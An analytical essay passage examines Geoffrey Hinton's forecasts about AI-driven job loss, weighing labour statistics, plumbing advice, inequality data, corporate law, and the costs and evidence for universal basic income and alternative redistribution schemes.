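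Workers themselves report far more job losses. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and three times as many credited AI with a promotion, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of the whole workforce would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count. But that estimate is based on fewer than 40 respondents, who may not have known why their employer let them go.

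Weak hiring has several other explanations. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to above 5% between March 2022 and July 2023, which made expansion more expensive. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Few employers had reorganised their offices around ChatGPT by April 2023, five months after its release, so AI doesn't explain the start of the white-collar decline as well as it explains the widening gap among young workers since 2025. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely, which fits either AI or a move to cheaper workers abroad.

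### The forecast for 2026

Hinton said on CNN in December 2025 that AI would have "the capabilities to replace many, many jobs" in 2026. Ma (2025) opens *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better* by paraphrasing this as improvement "enough to wipe out more human workers". Hinton was talking about what AI would be able to do, and didn't say that employers would have replaced the workers by the end of the year.

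He based the forecast on a trend in which the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every seven months. In the fuller wording from SlashGear's *'Godfather Of AI' Has A Grim Prediction For Jobs In 2026*, he said AI had gone from a minute's worth of coding to projects about an hour long. He expected that in a few years it would manage software projects that take months, and that very few people would then be needed for them.

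Progress in 2026 was faster than his trend. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. His forecast about capabilities has held up well, but employment has changed far more slowly. EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (July 2026) introduced an interview with the economist Jed Kolko by noting how little AI had yet affected labor markets. As he had with radiologists, Hinton made the mistake of going straight from what AI could do to what employers would do, though he worded this forecast more carefully. His prediction about software engineers still has a few years to run.

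### "Train to be a plumber"

Near the end of the podcast, Bartlett asked what Hinton would tell his children to do about job displacement. Hinton replied that he had worked at Google for ten years and they had enough money. When Bartlett asked what he would say if they didn't, Hinton suggested training to be a plumber and added that plumbers are "pretty well paid".

His reason, which he had given earlier, was that it would be "a long time" before AI was as good as people at physical manipulation. But he does not think plumbing is safe for good, because he expects superintelligent machines to "get to be better than us at everything". If they arrive in 10 to 20 years, as he guessed, someone who starts an apprenticeship at 20 will be between 30 and 40. Robots might take longer, but by his own estimates the advice holds for the first part of a career and perhaps not the rest.

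For now, the exposure rankings support Hinton. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale compared seven measures of AI exposure, which disagreed about many office jobs but strongly agreed that plumbers had minimal exposure. In August the US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorted occupations into four exposure categories, from low to very high. Its low-exposure examples include firefighters and dental hygienists, while customer service representatives are in the very high group. The bureau warns against reading the categories as forecasts of job losses. They also mostly measure exposure to language models, so they can't show how soon robots might do plumbing work.

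Robotics results are a better test of Hinton's reasoning. Nordqvist cites two from Stanford's *AI Index 2026*. The best system succeeded 89.4% of the time on a set of short manipulation tasks, but the leading team in a competition on longer household activities completed only 12.4% of them. Both tests took place in simulation, without the corroded fittings and awkward crawl spaces of a real house. Robots are a long way from doing a plumber's job, although that 12.4% could rise quickly.

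The pay is decent too. The table combines the bureau's projections for 2025 to 2035, as Nordqvist reports them, with its median wage figures for May 2024, when the median for all American workers was $49,500. The job totals are estimates based on the projected growth rates.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025, roughly | Projected new jobs by 2035 | Median pay, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 500,000 | 34,500 | $62,970 |
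| Electricians | 840,000 | 75,900 | $62,350 |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.7 million | 847,300 | $34,900 |

Becoming a plumber is good advice for a young person who likes practical work, but it can't be the answer for office workers in general. If a tenth of the 18 million Americans in office and administrative support retrained as plumbers, the trade would grow from half a million people to 2.3 million, and there isn't nearly five times as much plumbing work to do. The bureau expects about 42,000 openings for plumbers a year, mostly to replace people who leave. At that rate, it would take about 43 years to place all 1.8 million office workers, even if no school leavers took any of the openings.

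Even with other manual jobs included, the three occupations in the table should gain only about 960,000 jobs in ten years, roughly half the number needed. Nearly nine in ten of those jobs are in home care, which pays little more than half what plumbing does. If office workers moved into the better-paid trades in large numbers, they would push down wages there, while customers who had lost their own salaries would put off home improvements.

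## Who gets the gains, and what a basic income would fix

If AI replaces office workers on the scale Hinton expects, the money that used to pay their wages will go to someone else. He told Bartlett that in a society that shared things out fairly, a big rise in productivity would make everybody better off. As things stand, he expects the people who lose their jobs to become poorer and the companies that supply or use AI to become richer.

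### Ten workers in a call center

Suppose a call center pays ten people £25,000 a year each. It replaces nine of them with an AI system that costs £50,000 a year, so its annual bill falls by £175,000, from £250,000 to £75,000. If the AI costs its supplier £10,000 a year to run, the supplier makes £40,000. Together the two companies gain £215,000 a year, and the nine workers lose £225,000.

Even if the companies handed over every pound, the workers would be £10,000 short, because the call center handles the same calls as before and somebody now has to pay for the computing. Society has gained nine people's time, but total income grows only if they do other useful work or if AI also produces more of what people want. Hinton's fair society could therefore compensate displaced workers quite easily if they found new jobs. If they never did, it could compensate them only if AI raised output as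 well as cutting staff. Hinton expects AI to raise output eventually. He told Bartlett that if superintelligent machines work for us, we get "lots of goods and services for not much effort".

The owner may not keep the £175,000 for long. Rival call centers can buy the same AI and cut their prices, which passes the saving on to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Hinton's main example also fits his mechanism poorly, because if the health service that employs his niece is publicly funded, the saving from her faster letters goes to taxpayers or patients rather than to an owner. But lower prices do little to compensate the nine workers, who have each lost a salary and save only a few pounds on their phone bills.

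AI suppliers may not get rich either. In *'Godfather of AI' predicts mass unemployment is on its way*, Fore cites HSBC's November 2025 estimates that OpenAI might need more than $207 billion to support its growth. The bank did not expect the company to make a profit before 2030. Many investors in Britain's railways lost heavily in the 1840s, but the railways remained in use. If AI companies sell their products below cost, Hinton will have been wrong about who gains, but replacing people will be even cheaper for employers.

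The Industrial Revolution, his favourite comparison, gives the mechanism some support. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages later grew roughly in step with productivity, but by then they had lagged for sixty years, longer than a working life.

### Inequality so far

The labor share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to the owners of capital. In American businesses outside farming, it fell from about 63% in 2000 to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began its series in 1947. The decline is in the direction Hinton predicts, but most of it came before ChatGPT, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions, the growth of dominant companies and older kinds of automation. AI may be adding to the decline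 now, but the overall figure can't show how much.

Higher profits go mainly to people who are already rich. The wealthiest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of the shares held by households.

AI could narrow the gaps among workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved about 14% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled improved by about a third, while the best barely changed. This helps weak agents who keep their jobs, but it may hurt wages, since an employer has less reason to pay for experience once a beginner with an assistant performs nearly as well.

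In *AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), Emma Rockall, Marina Mendes Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli of the International Monetary Fund used British household data to model AI's effects on wages and wealth. In their model, AI could reduce wage inequality, because it displaces some highly paid people, and still increase wealth inequality, because those same people own more of the assets that rise in value. Hinton talks about "rich and poor" without separating wages from wealth, and his forecast is more convincing for wealth.

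He also told Bartlett that the size of the gap "basically tells you how nice a society is". Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett made the best-known case for this in *The Spirit Level* (2009), which found that more unequal rich countries tend to have more prisoners and more violence. Critics replied that several of the correlations depend on which countries are included, so "basically" is too strong.

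### "That is the capitalist system"

Hinton told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that AI will "make a few people much richer and most people poorer" (Ma, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*). He added, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." He made the same point to Bloomberg weeks later, saying the problem lay in how we organise society.

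Hinton is right that the same machine can have different effects under different owners. If the ten call-center workers owned the business, they could buy the AI and all work fewer hours. But the machine's design matters too. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that companies can design machines either to replace workers or to make them more useful, and that the choice affects wages. Hinton tends to take the design as given and argue about who gets the money.

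Asked in the Bloomberg interview whether the industry's investments could pay off without destroying jobs, Hinton said he believed they couldn't, and that "to make money you're going to have to replace human labor". Ma's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon were expected to spend $420 billion in their next fiscal year.

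To recover $420 billion over five years with a 10% annual return, the companies would need about $110 billion a year on top of their running costs. If they spent $420 billion every year, they would need about $550 billion a year. American employers spend roughly $15 trillion a year on wages and benefits, so AI that made their staff 4% more productive could cover it. No one need be replaced if businesses use the extra capacity to produce more. So "can't" is too strong, though selling a replacement for a £25,000 worker is the easier way to charge a high price.

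A milder version of the argument appeared in late 2026. According to 新浪财经, which cites a report by the technology site InfoQ on 25 November, Hinton said that mass unemployment is an unintended consequence of AI companies' leaders trying to make enormous profits. The wording is secondhand and may be a paraphrase. It is compatible with what he told Bloomberg if "unintended" means "unwanted", because a company that sells AI as a substitute for staff intends the staff to go but has no interest in whether they find other work.

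Hinton told Bartlett that big companies are "legally required to try and maximize profits", but many lawyers disagree. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court wrote that modern corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. Courts also rarely overrule directors who can give a business reason for a decision. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, is closer to Hinton's view. He argued in 2015 that directors may look after workers only as a means of benefiting shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose.

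Companies face pressure to cut staff regardless of the law. A call center that keeps ten workers while its rival manages with one will lose customers, and its shareholders can replace the directors. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton compared capitalist competition to natural selection at the Sana AI Summit. He was explaining what kind of beings AI companies might create, but the comparison applies at least as well to employers.

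His remedy is "highly regulated capitalism", which he said "seems to work best". He wants rules under which companies can profit only by doing things that are good for people in general. He gave Google Search as an example of a business that didn't need such rules and YouTube as one that does, because it profits from showing people more and more extreme videos.

Regulation of this kind works better for video feeds than for jobs. A regulator can forbid a harmful way of choosing videos and leave the useful part of YouTube alone. A rule against replacing call-center workers would also block the rise in productivity that Hinton wants everybody to share. Governments could slow the change with notice periods or severance pay, but they would have to tax and redistribute to spread the gains. Hinton has proposed no employment rule, and he is pessimistic about the people who would write one. He said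 regulation is the politicians' job, which is "not so good" if the companies own the politicians.

### What he told Downing Street

Hinton's best-known proposal for redistribution is a universal basic income. On *Newsnight* in May 2024, he said he "was consulted by people in Downing Street" and "advised them that universal basic income was a good idea", according to HRreview's *AI ‘Godfather’ “very worried” about AI taking mundane jobs*. His reason was inequality. He said AI would increase wealth, but the money would go to the rich "and not the people whose jobs get lost", in TechSpot's version of the quotation.

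He didn't say whom he had advised, or when. "People in Downing Street" could mean the prime minister, political advisers or civil servants. Hinton became a public voice on AI's dangers only in May 2023, so the conversation probably took place in the following year, under Rishi Sunak. Saying that Hinton advised the British government to adopt the policy is an overstatement, because it implies a formal proposal. A government spokesperson told the press there were "no plans to introduce a universal basic income".

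Jason Stockwood, a minister in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, has since called for a basic income to cushion job losses from AI, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*. A basic income was not government policy when he spoke.

Hinton's remarks on a universal basic income are consistent, although he sounded less enthusiastic by 2025. In 2024 he recommended the payment as an answer to inequality. In 2025 he was answering a different question, about what people would do with their lives. When Bartlett suggested a basic income, Hinton called it "a good start" that "stops people starving", and added that many people's dignity is tied up with their job. In September he told the *Financial Times* that it "won't deal with human dignity". Ma describes him as dismissing the idea, which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has promoted for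 years, but Hinton has not withdrawn his 2024 recommendation.

### Income, purpose and bargaining power

A basic income helps most with lost income, but it would replace only part of it. Hinton said it would hurt people's dignity if the government gave them "the same money just to sit around". No serious proposal would pay people as much as they had earned, so a paralegal who went from a salary to a basic income would struggle to pay the rent well before dignity became a concern.

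Hinton stresses the problem of lost purpose. He told Bartlett that people need to feel "they're contributing something, they're useful". A regular payment can give someone time to care for a parent or run a football club, but it doesn't provide colleagues or a reason to get up in the morning.

Hinton says less about lost bargaining power, which may be the most serious of the three. While jobs exist, a basic income strengthens workers, because someone with money coming in can turn down a bad offer. If employers no longer need workers, threatening to quit or strike gives them no leverage. Recipients would then depend on a payment that the government could freeze or cut, with only their votes to protect it. Hinton's worry about companies owning politicians applies strongly here, but he hasn't used it as an argument against a basic income.

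### Would people be unhappy anyway?

The most direct test of the dignity objection took place in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to do paid work, to receive the same amount of money without working, or to a control group that received neither. Work improved people's mental well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This is very nearly Hinton's comparison, and the result supports him, though refugees with almost nothing to do all day are an extreme case.

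However, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, though they still had no job and little else had changed. Much of the misery of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what society expects of a person that age. Similarly, Andrew Clark (2003) found that losing a job hurt people in Britain less if many others around them were also out of work. If AI made joblessness normal, the shame might fade. Hinton, who retired at 75 and told Bartlett in earnest that he was "unemployed", has found plenty to do, but he has money and an audience.

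Two large basic-income trials provide less evidence about his claim than people often assume. In the first, Kela, Finland's social insurance agency, randomly chose 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 and paid them €560 a month throughout 2017 and 2018, whether or not they found work. In the second year, they worked about six days more than the control group, although a change in the benefit rules that year makes the cause uncertain. In a phone survey near the end, recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group. Only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group responded, and happier people may have been more likely to do so.

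The €560 was about what these people already received in unemployment benefit, so the trial compared an unconditional income with a similar conditional one, not with a job. The results suggest that people feel better when an office isn't checking on them.

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund, ran the American trial from late 2020 to late 2023. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that those on the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours less a week and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. Their income apart from the payments fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the control group. Stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the effect had faded by the second. That fits Hinton's view that money alone doesn't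 make people happy, but most of these people had jobs, so lack of work can't explain why the effect faded.

Neither trial resembles mass displacement. The recipients lived among neighbors who still went to work, they could look for jobs in a normal labor market, and they knew the payments would stop. Nobody had to raise taxes to fund the payments. We can learn from such a trial how individuals use an extra $1,000, but not what happens to a town when half the offices close.

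### The bill in Britain

Britain has about 43 million adults below state pension age. Paying each of them £100 a week, roughly the basic Universal Credit allowance for a single person, would cost £224 billion a year. (Pensioners already receive a state pension of more than twice that amount, so this example leaves them alone.)

The government could recover some of this by abolishing the tax-free allowance for people of working age. Taxing the first £12,570 of their income at 20% would bring in £2,514 from each of about 30 million taxpayers, or £75 billion. That leaves about £150 billion to find. Income tax raised a little over £300 billion in 2024–25, so receipts would have to rise by another half. Cutting other benefits would reduce the bill, but people who lost as much in benefits as they gained from the payment would be no better off.

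Even at that cost, someone who had lost a job paying the median full-time salary of about £39,000 would receive £5,200 a year. Doubling the payment would raise the gross cost to nearly £450 billion, far more than income tax brings in.

If Hinton is right, a basic income would be harder to fund. Most income tax comes from wages, and displaced workers would stop paying it just as they came to depend on the basic income. The Treasury would have to collect more from profits, many of which would belong to American companies. Britain's digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces, raised only about £0.8 billion in 2024–25.

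### Taxes, shares and guaranteed jobs

Several people in the industry have proposed other ways to share the gains. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2025 that the government might take about 3% of AI companies' revenue and redistribute it. At that rate, the industry would need annual revenue of more than $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, to pay every American adult $1,000 a month. A 3% levy could fund retraining, which is closer to Senator Mark Kelly's September 2025 proposal for a fund that AI companies would pay into.

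Public ownership would give citizens a direct claim on profits. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in which every American would have a stake. Alaska has done this with oil since 1982, and its fund paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. A fund has an advantage over a tax if AI profits turn out to be enormous, since its value rises with them, but it would also share the investors' losses. It might also give citizens a little more bargaining power, because owners can vote on what a company does, provided the government lets citizens use those votes.

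Altman has also suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would receive a share of a future model's computing power to use, sell or give away. TechSpot doubted that many people would prefer it to money. Elon Musk promises a "universal high income" once AI has taken all the jobs, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*. Neither proposal is worth much to displaced workers until someone explains who would fund it.

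Bernie Sanders is more concerned with power at work. In his October 2025 report, he called for a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and worker-elected directors. Of these ideas, only the shorter week is meant to share out the remaining jobs. It would do little in the call center, though, because one person's work divided among ten comes to half a day a week each.

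A job guarantee addresses Hinton's dignity objection most directly. From 2020, Austria's employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, a small town that includes Marienthal, where sociologists had documented the despair of laid-off textile workers in the 1930s. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found participants had more structure in their days, more social contact and greater well-being. Some of the jobs were in gardening and carpentry, which AI can't yet do. Hinton expects machines to do all of these jobs better than people in the long run. Participants might then wonder whether anyone needed their work, and Hinton thinks feeling needed is what matters most.

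Hinton does not appear to have endorsed any of these schemes, although he shared a stage with Sanders a month after the report came out. When Bartlett said urgent action was needed, Hinton agreed, but said what to do "depends very much on the political system", and political systems were "all going in the wrong direction at present".
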